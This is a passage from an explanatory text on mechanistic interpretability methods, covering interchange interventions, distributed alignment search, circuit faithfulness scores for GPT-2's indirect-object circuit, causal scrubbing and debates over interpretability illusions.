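
Even a large effect may have more to do with the rest of the system than with the ablated part. Hu and colleagues describe a case in zebra finches where suddenly silencing one of the brain regions involved in song disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary loss. Their explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs circuits further downstream.

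A network can hold a variable in its activations without using it to compute the output. Researchers often look for variables with a probe, a small model they train to read a variable from the activations. Geiger and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that hold x + y, x + y + z and z. The output depends only on the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's activation never changes the output.

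They found a similar gap in BERT, which they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when both contain several words such as "every" and "no". It reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples. The rule they tested compares corresponding phrases in the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea", and combines the results. At each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly, ran swaps between all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the answer the rule predicted. For almost every variable in the rule, they found a location where this group was sizeable, so BERT followed the rule on some inputs. Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but interventions showed that BERT used it at only a few.

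### Variables spread over many neurons

A failed interchange intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. If swapping an activation in the three-number network leaves the answer at 6, the network might still compute x + y and store it somewhere else. The test refutes only the combined claim that the network computes x + y and stores it in that activation.

The variable might also be spread across several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons encode the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron's activation is a mixture of both inputs. The network outputs "true" when the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

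Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first neuron carried the first input, replacing its activation with the one from the source would make both inputs 1 and the answer "true". Instead, the activations add up to only 1.54, and the answer is "false". But if the researcher first rotates the pair of activations back by 20 degrees, the two inputs reappear as separate coordinates. She can then swap the first coordinate, rotate the result forward again and let the network continue. The network now answers "true", as predicted.

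The general version works for any number of neurons. Let h<sub>b</sub> and h<sub>s</sub> be the lists of activations for the base and the source, and let R be a rotation. Let P be the operation that keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I the operation that leaves everything unchanged. The new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big)$$

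When k = 1, the variable lies along a single direction. If v is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, the formula simplifies to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

The intervention moves the base activations along v until their component in that direction matches the source's, without changing the components perpendicular to v.

Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training. It starts from an arbitrary R and adjusts it step by step to reduce

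$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(N_R^{\,s}(b),\; H^{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where N<sub>R</sub><sup>s</sup>(b) is the network's output after the rotated swap. The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to the answer that the rule predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed. The search looks for whichever directions make the hypothesis succeed, and a large network may contain such directions by accident, so a good score for one account means little unless rival accounts score worse under the same search.

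Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural rule works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They compared this rule with two others that also solve the task. In one, the only intermediate variable is whether the left pair matches. In the other, it is the identity of the first object, and all the computation happens in the final step.

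In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the natural rule reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first hidden layer. The account with only the left pair reached 0.90, and the one with the first object reached 0.52, about chance. When the researchers searched for the natural rule in groups of whole neurons, without rotation, the best score was 0.60. If they had stopped there, they would have wrongly rejected the rule. All these scores are for training data, so they may be somewhat too high.

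The account with only the left pair is compatible with the natural rule, because a network that computes both comparisons also computes the left one. The third account is a rival to the natural rule, so its failure is more informative.

### Computed values and stored ingredients

In the three-number example, an answer of 12 is also consistent with the activation holding x and y separately, without having added them. Swapping the whole activation would replace both numbers, and a later part of the network could then add them. As long as the researcher swaps the whole activation, no choice of source can distinguish this possibility from an activation that holds only the sum.

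A researcher can separate the rival rules by looking for a part of the activation that carries x alone. If she finds one, replacing it with its value from the run on (4, 5, 6) changes the output to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network has kept only the sum, no such part exists.

Geiger and colleagues made this check using distributed alignment search on a network that compared pairs of objects. After finding the directions that recorded whether the left pair matched, they searched for a second rotation within those directions that would isolate the identity of the first object. The best score was 0.51, so the network seems to have kept the result of the comparison and not the objects.

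The opposite result came from a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". An account with a variable for whether the first word implies the second achieved an IIA of 1.00. But part of the space of directions matched to that variable carried the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The directions stored the two words, and BERT must have worked out the relation between them later. Even a perfect score did not show that the network had already computed the variable at that point.

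### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-weight language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The first checks whether the price is above the lower limit, then checks the upper limit in the final step. The second checks the price against each limit separately and outputs yes if it passes both checks. The third calculates the midpoint of the two limits and checks whether the price is within half the distance between the limits from that midpoint. The fourth stores the two limits as a single unit and compares the price with them at the end.

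These accounts can predict different answers for the same pair of prompts. Suppose the base prompt has limits of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 1.00, so the answer is no. The source prompt has limits of 3.00 and 8.00 and a price of 5.00. If the swapped activation records whether the price is above the lower limit, the swap changes it from false to true. Since the base price is also below 6.00, Alpaca's answer should change to yes. If the activation carries the limits, Alpaca should compare 1.00 with the range from 3.00 to 8.00 and still answer no. If it carries the midpoint, the new midpoint of 5.50 is too far from 1.00, so the answer should still be no.

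To find the activations, they extended distributed alignment search so that it also learned how many rotated coordinates each variable needed. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at a range of prompt positions and reported the best result for each account. For comparison, they measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with random rotations.

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
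|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The midpoint account scores 0.70, only about 0.10 above its random-rotation baseline, while the boundary accounts exceed their baselines by 0.36 to 0.40. This is good evidence that Alpaca represents the results of boundary checks. The two boundary accounts are compatible, since the first leaves out one of the checks.

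The evidence against the other two accounts is weaker. Wu and colleagues point out that failing to find a variable doesn't prove it's absent, because the network may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate. They add that even a perfect score would identify one correct description of the network, not necessarily the only one.

They then tested the learned rotation on new prompts. In one test, they fitted the rotation for the lower-limit account on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49. Its IIA was 0.94 on those prompts and 0.95 on prompts with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The score should have fallen if the rotation had picked out something specific to the original prices.

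To test the two-check account, researchers put irrelevant text from 20 GPT-4-written passages in front of the instructions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.83, compared with 0.86 on the original prompts. It was also 0.83 when the prompts asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84 on both sets of changed prompts, so there was little room for a higher IIA. The second change is especially useful because it provides evidence against the possibility that the activations merely held the word Alpaca was about to output.

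The changed prompts also revealed a spurious alignment. The researchers ran the same search on an untrained network of the same design, which couldn't do the task, and found rotations with an IIA as high as 0.69. On the changed prompts, its IIA dropped to zero.

A further test is less convincing. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of 0.71 for the account with two checks. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer, and they emphasise that 0.71 is far above its accuracy of zero. But zero is the wrong comparison, because a swap with no effect could still count as a success. It would leave Alpaca's wrong answer in place, which would match the account's prediction whenever that prediction was the opposite of the correct answer to the base prompt. With only two possible answers, that could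 easily happen about half the time.

The study covers a narrow domain. Prices ran from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and the limits were always between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. The successful accounts also treat "is the price above the lower limit?" as a single step. To answer that question, Alpaca might compare the two decimal numbers with a general procedure or with a collection of partial rules. Either would produce the same true-or-false variable, so swapping that variable can't show which one Alpaca uses.

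## What do circuit scores averaged over many prompts show?

Researchers who publish a circuit usually support it more with averages over many prompts, such as the circuit's faithfulness, than with single, carefully chosen swaps. The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

### A circuit for finding the missing name

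In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

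They proposed that the model finds all the names so far, removes any name that appears more than once, and then outputs the name that is left.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. At each stage, they took the signal that one head sends to the components already in the circuit and replaced it with the corresponding signal from a prompt with three unrelated names. They looked for heads whose replaced signals had a large effect, and found 26. Duplicate-token heads respond at the second "John" and signal where the first one was. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and because of the inhibition signal they mostly copy "Mary".

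Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles separately. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it looked only at one particular name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence of what the individual heads do, which the circuit's overall scores don't measure.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

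All three of Wang and colleagues' scores use the average lead of the correct name over the repeated one:

$$D(C) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[s_C(\text{correct name}; x) - s_C(\text{repeated name}; x)\big]$$

Here X is the set of sampled prompts, and s<sub>C</sub> is the raw score a name gets when only the circuit C runs. For the whole model M, the lead is 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

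A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that the gap |D(M) − D(C)| is small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead. Other researchers report the ratio D(C)/D(M), or first subtract the score that remains when they ablate everything, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic.

The gap compares the circuit's average lead with the model's, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel. For example, if the model's lead was 3.56 on every prompt, a circuit with a lead of 7.12 on half the prompts and no lead on the other half would have a gap of zero.

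A faithful circuit can also leave out components that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough to produce the answer. One copy alone would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because other heads took over when they ablated the name movers and the lead fell by only 5%. They therefore added completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same components. For every subset K of the circuit, the following should be small:

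$$|D(C \setminus K) - D(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example with two copies, removing the copy the researcher found leaves the circuit empty, but the model still works, so the difference is large.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and the differences were all small. They then built subsets one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The circuit was therefore incomplete, although the random subsets had suggested otherwise.

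Minimality requires every component to contribute something. A component v passes if there is some subset K of the other components for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

$$|D(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - D(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value, although some contributed little more than that.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests on random subsets of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. The gap may have been small because the two omissions cancelled out, since the backup heads raise the correct name's score and the other omitted heads lower it.

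None of these scores has an obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model matched the ideal, which shows that the standard can be met. Those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

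### Causal scrubbing

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on what the researcher thinks each component does. The score would stay the same if she exchanged the labels of the duplicate-token heads and the name movers. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that does use the labels. An interchange intervention checks whether a swap changes the answer as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every swap that, according to the labels, should leave the answer unchanged.

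For example, suppose the hypothesis about the network that adds three numbers is that one activation carries S = x + y and that a final step adds z. The test runs as follows.

1. Choose a reference input at random, such as (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6.
2. For the activation that supposedly carries S, choose a random input with the same value of S, such as (3, 0, 8).
3. For the route that supposedly carries z, choose a random input with the same z, such as (7, 5, 3).
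4. Give every component that supposedly doesn't matter its activation on an unrelated input, such as (9, 4, 1).
5. Repeat the procedure further back. The activation for S should depend only on x and y, so take x from any input where x is 3, take y from any input where y is 0, and use unrelated inputs for everything else that feeds into it.
6. Run the network with this mixture of activations, record how well it does, and average over many reference inputs.

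If the hypothesis is correct, the network still answers 6. If the activation carries only x and a later part of the network adds y, the network takes y from the unrelated input and answers 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

The result is usually a percentage of performance recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

L is the average loss, a measure of error, and L<sub>random</sub> is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not increase the loss.

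Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while another head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the researchers added details about how the pair of heads computes its checks, the hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. It recovered 84% with details about the other head instead, and 72% with both sets.

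They also tested a common account of induction, in which, when a word repeats, the model predicts whatever followed it last time. The simple version recovered 35% in a two-layer model. A version that allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by more routes recovered 86%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a vaguer hypothesis permits fewer swaps, so it can score higher than a more detailed one without being a better explanation. In a later comment on the post, one of the method's creators wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" about such scores, and called the results for the indirect-object circuit mediocre.

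Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the test data. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, "John" is both the name that appears twice and the subject of the last clause. An activation that marks repeated names and one that marks the subject of the last clause would permit the same swaps. To tell them apart, a researcher needs prompts in which the repeated name is not the subject of the last clause.

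### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues wrote some prompts of this kind by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name. For example, they added "Mary had a good day" to a story where John and Mary go to the store and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. Both names now appear twice, so an algorithm that removes repeated names has no name left to output. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the increase was not caused simply by adding a sentence.

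They tested only the whole model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the model and the circuit. They generated 200 prompts of each type, with the correct name appearing once, twice or three times and the repeated subject always appearing twice.

| Mentions of the correct name | Lead in the whole model | Lead in the circuit | Faithfulness (ratio) |
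|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit solved prompts on which its supposed algorithm should fail, and by a larger margin than the full model did. Its faithfulness of 2.586 is a poor result, because a faithful circuit should perform poorly on the same prompts as the model. Without the model's scores for comparison, the circuit's scores would look like impressive generalisation.

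Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers run the circuit. In the intact model, duplicate-token heads can respond to any repeated name. The published circuit includes them only at the second "John", because that was the only repetition in the original prompts. When researchers isolate the circuit, they replace the activity of these heads at all other positions with averages. The circuit therefore receives the signal that "John" is repeated but not the signal that "Mary" is, which in effect marks "John" as the name to reject. The same happens on the original prompts, but it does no harm there because "John" is the only repeated name.

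The intact model gets no such hint and still usually chooses "Mary", so the three-step algorithm does not fully describe what it does. The correct name's lead shrinks as that name appears more often. This would make sense if the model counted repetition against a name without ruling it out, and also used some other cue, such as which name is the subject of the last clause. Neither experiment shows which cues the model combines.

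The original list of components fit the altered prompts better than the original algorithm did. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they recovered all the heads of the original circuit, with some extra connections from the added words. The overlap in connections was 92% with two mentions of the correct name and 85% with three. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair as a description of where the computation happens, but the heads must carry out a more complicated procedure than the one Wang and colleagues described.

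### One circuit for several mechanisms

Averaging over a set of prompts may also mean averaging over different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit on addition prompts, one on entity-binding prompts and one on an equal mixture, each containing 5% of the model's connections.

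| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture does well on both, but its scores don't show whether it contains one shared mechanism or two separate ones. Only 2% of its connections are absent from both single-task circuits, which suggests that the search merged two mechanisms rather than discovering a shared one.

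To see whether this also happens within a single task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on a related one. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the related variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across three models, transfer worked in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

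Some of the failures were large. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth object.

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In the other 35, transfer worked both ways in 15, one way in 16 and neither way in 4. Three of the five addition pairs transferred both ways and the other two transferred one way, though only Llama was tested on addition. All nine sequence completion pairs transferred both ways. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one variant may need only some of the components that the other needs. The results still show that faithfulness on one form of a task is weak evidence of faithfulness on another, even when a person would regard them as the same task.

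### Different circuits with the same score

Averages can hide several mechanisms in one circuit, and several circuits can also get the same high score on one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the indirect-object task when every connection outside them is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

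Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name on every test prompt but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that appear in either. Two random selections of the same sizes from the model's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46. In a series of 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had just 20 connections in common.

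Chen and colleagues infer that several mechanisms for the task operate side by side in the intact model. Their results more clearly support the weaker conclusion that more than one circuit can do the task in isolation. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections remained. So the other circuit doesn't work as an independent substitute inside the model. Its success in isolation may depend on the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit or on the absence of everything else.

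Their smallest circuit, for example, has only three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, yet it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that lowers the score of the names it attends to. The three connections carry the content that the head copies but not the signals that normally direct its attention. The head may therefore lower the score of every name in the prompt, and lower the score of "John" more because it appears twice. "Mary" would then usually score higher, even though no step in the circuit detects the duplicate or specifically suppresses it.

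A stricter score narrows the choice of circuits. Accuracy on this task depends only on which of two names scores higher. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared an objective based on the correct answer with one that required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections under the narrower objective and 34% under the broader one, so circuits found with the broader objective can still differ in most of their connections.

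### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

A researcher with several candidates will normally choose the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts as

$$F(C) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(x)\,\|\,p_C(x)\big)$$

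V is the set of prompts, and p<sub>M</sub>(x) and p<sub>C</sub>(x) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible output. D<sub>KL</sub> is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so errors on different prompts can't cancel in the average. On 100 other prompts, the researchers measured how often the circuit gave the model's own answer or, for a task about completing a range of years, an acceptable later year. They called two circuits of equal size misranked if the one with higher faithfulness gave such answers less often.

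They started from published circuits for four tasks and made alternatives by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for others. The table gives the share of pairs of alternatives that are ranked in the wrong order by faithfulness, for each kind of replacement used for the activations outside the circuit.

| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
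|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When the researchers replaced activations with zeros, picking the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was less reliable than picking at random for the later-year task. When the pick was wrong, the chosen circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers always measured behaviour using activations from other prompts, which gives an advantage to faithfulness scores based on the same replacement. But it shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of replacement, which has nothing to do with the circuit.

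Researchers disagree about what should replace an activation when they remove it. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, since later components may rely on the activation's usual level. They used averages instead, taken from prompts with three different names, because averages over ordinary prompts would still carry the information that a name was repeated. Redwood Research prefers to use an activation from a random prompt, because its values are realistic but unrelated to the current answer.

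Even this last method misranked circuits found by automated searches. Across four search methods, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The resulting loss was usually small, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points depending on the method. Differences of that size on 100 prompts could partly be due to chance, so the error rates probably overstate the problem. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large losses under zero ablation.

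Geng and colleagues suggest that ablation puts the remaining components in unfamiliar conditions, and that faithfulness partly measures how well circuits work in those conditions. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs for which the error persisted on new prompts. For each pair, they searched for places outside the circuits where restoring the model's original activations would correct the ranking. They succeeded for 96 pairs, and the corrections also held on prompts they hadn't used in the search. However, they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored activations may have supplied information that the circuit couldn't compute. They also acknowledge that a better match to the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

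### Circuits as approximations

A high average score supports a claim about localisation by showing that the chosen components are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on prompts like those in the sample, under a particular kind of ablation. It doesn't show that they are the only such components, and it is only weak evidence of their causal role, because the score doesn't depend on how researchers describe what they compute. It also doesn't show that the circuit matches the model on other kinds of prompts. The indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's lead for the correct name over the wrong one on the original templates, but adding one sentence made it diverge from the model.

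Defenders of circuit research can accept all this and still argue that an incomplete explanation can be useful. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to calling any one of them the mechanism. In the discussion of causal scrubbing, one of its creators said that partly correct explanations might be good enough for some purposes, but thought it equally possible that they were too incomplete to help. He proposed judging them by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

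Wang and colleagues' explanation passes a modest version of that test. They got the idea for the added sentence about Mary from their description of how the heads detect duplicates, which the faithfulness score had not tested. Adding the sentence raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, though they admit that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

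## How can an intervention succeed when the proposed rule is wrong?

Swapping an activation can make a network give the answer a proposed rule predicts, even if the network doesn't use that activation as the rule says. The swap may have produced the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. And if the researcher found the activation by searching, the search may have been flexible enough to succeed for almost any rule.

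### A swap that switches on an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it always holds 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

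Suppose the base is 3 and the source is 7, which gives hidden activations of (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). The researcher swaps the activations along a direction v that weights the first two units equally. The formula for swapping a single direction gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = (3,0,3) + \left(\tfrac{7}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0) = (5,2,3)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if v carried the input. The two runs differ in the first unit, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally constant.

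The researcher can detect the illusion with two checks. If she replaces the first two units completely, the activations become (7, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3. The output also stays at 3 if she removes the first unit from v and swaps only the second, which holds 0 in both runs.

This effect can easily arise in transformers. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so the neurons' activations can vary in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found contributed little to the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to encode the position of the repeated name. Then they swapped the activations along that direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, which should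 make the model favour the wrong name.

They ran the same search on the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
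| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP direction, the disconnected part is whatever cannot affect the MLP's output. Removing this part eliminates most of the direction's effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helps the correct name. For the residual-stream direction, the disconnected part is whatever the three main name-mover heads do not read. This direction passes both checks and is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real carrier of the position signal.

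The MLP illusion was modest by one measure, since the swap changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. The effect was stronger for facts, where the researchers found MLP directions that made a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of these directions or swapped the whole activation.

Checking for abnormally large activations would not reveal the problem because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, a swap along one direction never changes the activation by more than the ordinary difference between the two runs. A direction that has a larger effect than its whole component is not necessarily illusory, since even the paper's validated residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole activation. The warning sign is that swapping the whole component does nothing or has the opposite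 effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-unit network partly supports the objection about the definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we describe its hidden layer in rotated coordinates, v becomes the direction that carries the input. Calling v illusory therefore assumes that the original units are the right parts to analyze. They defend the corresponding assumption for transformers by arguing that MLPs and attention heads have observably different functions.

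They also concede that the MLP might contain two real position signals that cancel out. They find this unlikely because, by their account, such a direction should exist in every MLP between two communicating components, and near-perfect cancellation in all of them would be surprising. Even if the signals do exist, the MLP as a whole does not pass the position on to later layers, so it does not have the role one would infer from the successful swap.

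### Maps that fit any rule

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable by rotating the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search can use any reversible function instead, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that every layer has a different activation for every input, that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

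The network that adds three digits shows roughly how this can happen. If every input produces a different activation, each activation identifies its input. A map can then attach any label to the activation, including x + y, even if the network never adds x and y. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the swap combines the source's label, 9, with the identity of the base input. No input produces that combination, so the map can convert it into any activation that makes the network output 12. If both inputs have the same label, the swap changes nothing, which is what the rule predicts. The intervention therefore gets a perfect score even though the map has done the addition.

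Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 0.80 with an untrained network. For the indirect-object task, they tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. This algorithm matched untrained models of every size tested with an IIA of 1.00. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover these results.

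The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 1.00 both before and after that point. Flexible maps also made it harder to locate variables. With rotations, the IIA for comparing pairs fell sharply in the third layer of the trained network, but with flexible maps it was near perfect in every layer.

The exception was the hypothesis that the network stores only the first object's identity, which stayed at about 0.50 with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough. A search can fail to find a suitable map even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

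The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. In response to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues accept the result for a minimal definition of implementation, since even a contrived map would let a researcher control the network in the rule's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

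One example is a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One unit records whether the left pair matches, while another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit records whether the right pair matches, although someone could work it out from the values of the other two units. To make the circuit behave as if the left pair didn't match, a researcher would have to overwrite the first unit and also rewire the second so that it depended only on the right pair. If interventions this elaborate are allowed, the circuit counts as implementing the rule that compares each pair separately, but few people would say it works that way.

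Geiger and colleagues would restrict the map because researchers usually want to predict behaviour they haven't observed. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by judging each pair separately, she should be able to handle arrows too, once she can tell up from down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect such success on a new task. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found suitable maps strikingly hard to learn, but that was true only of the first-object account. The other algorithms were easy to align, even with untrained networks.

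Researchers often allow only rotations, but this restriction can make them miss variables. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a way that linear methods can't isolate. However, they describe small recurrent networks that do so when repeating a sequence, using an activation's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. Sutter and colleagues found that scores from rotations tracked the Pythia model's growing ability much better than scores from flexible maps did, but sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the solution.

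### Causes that an ablation misses

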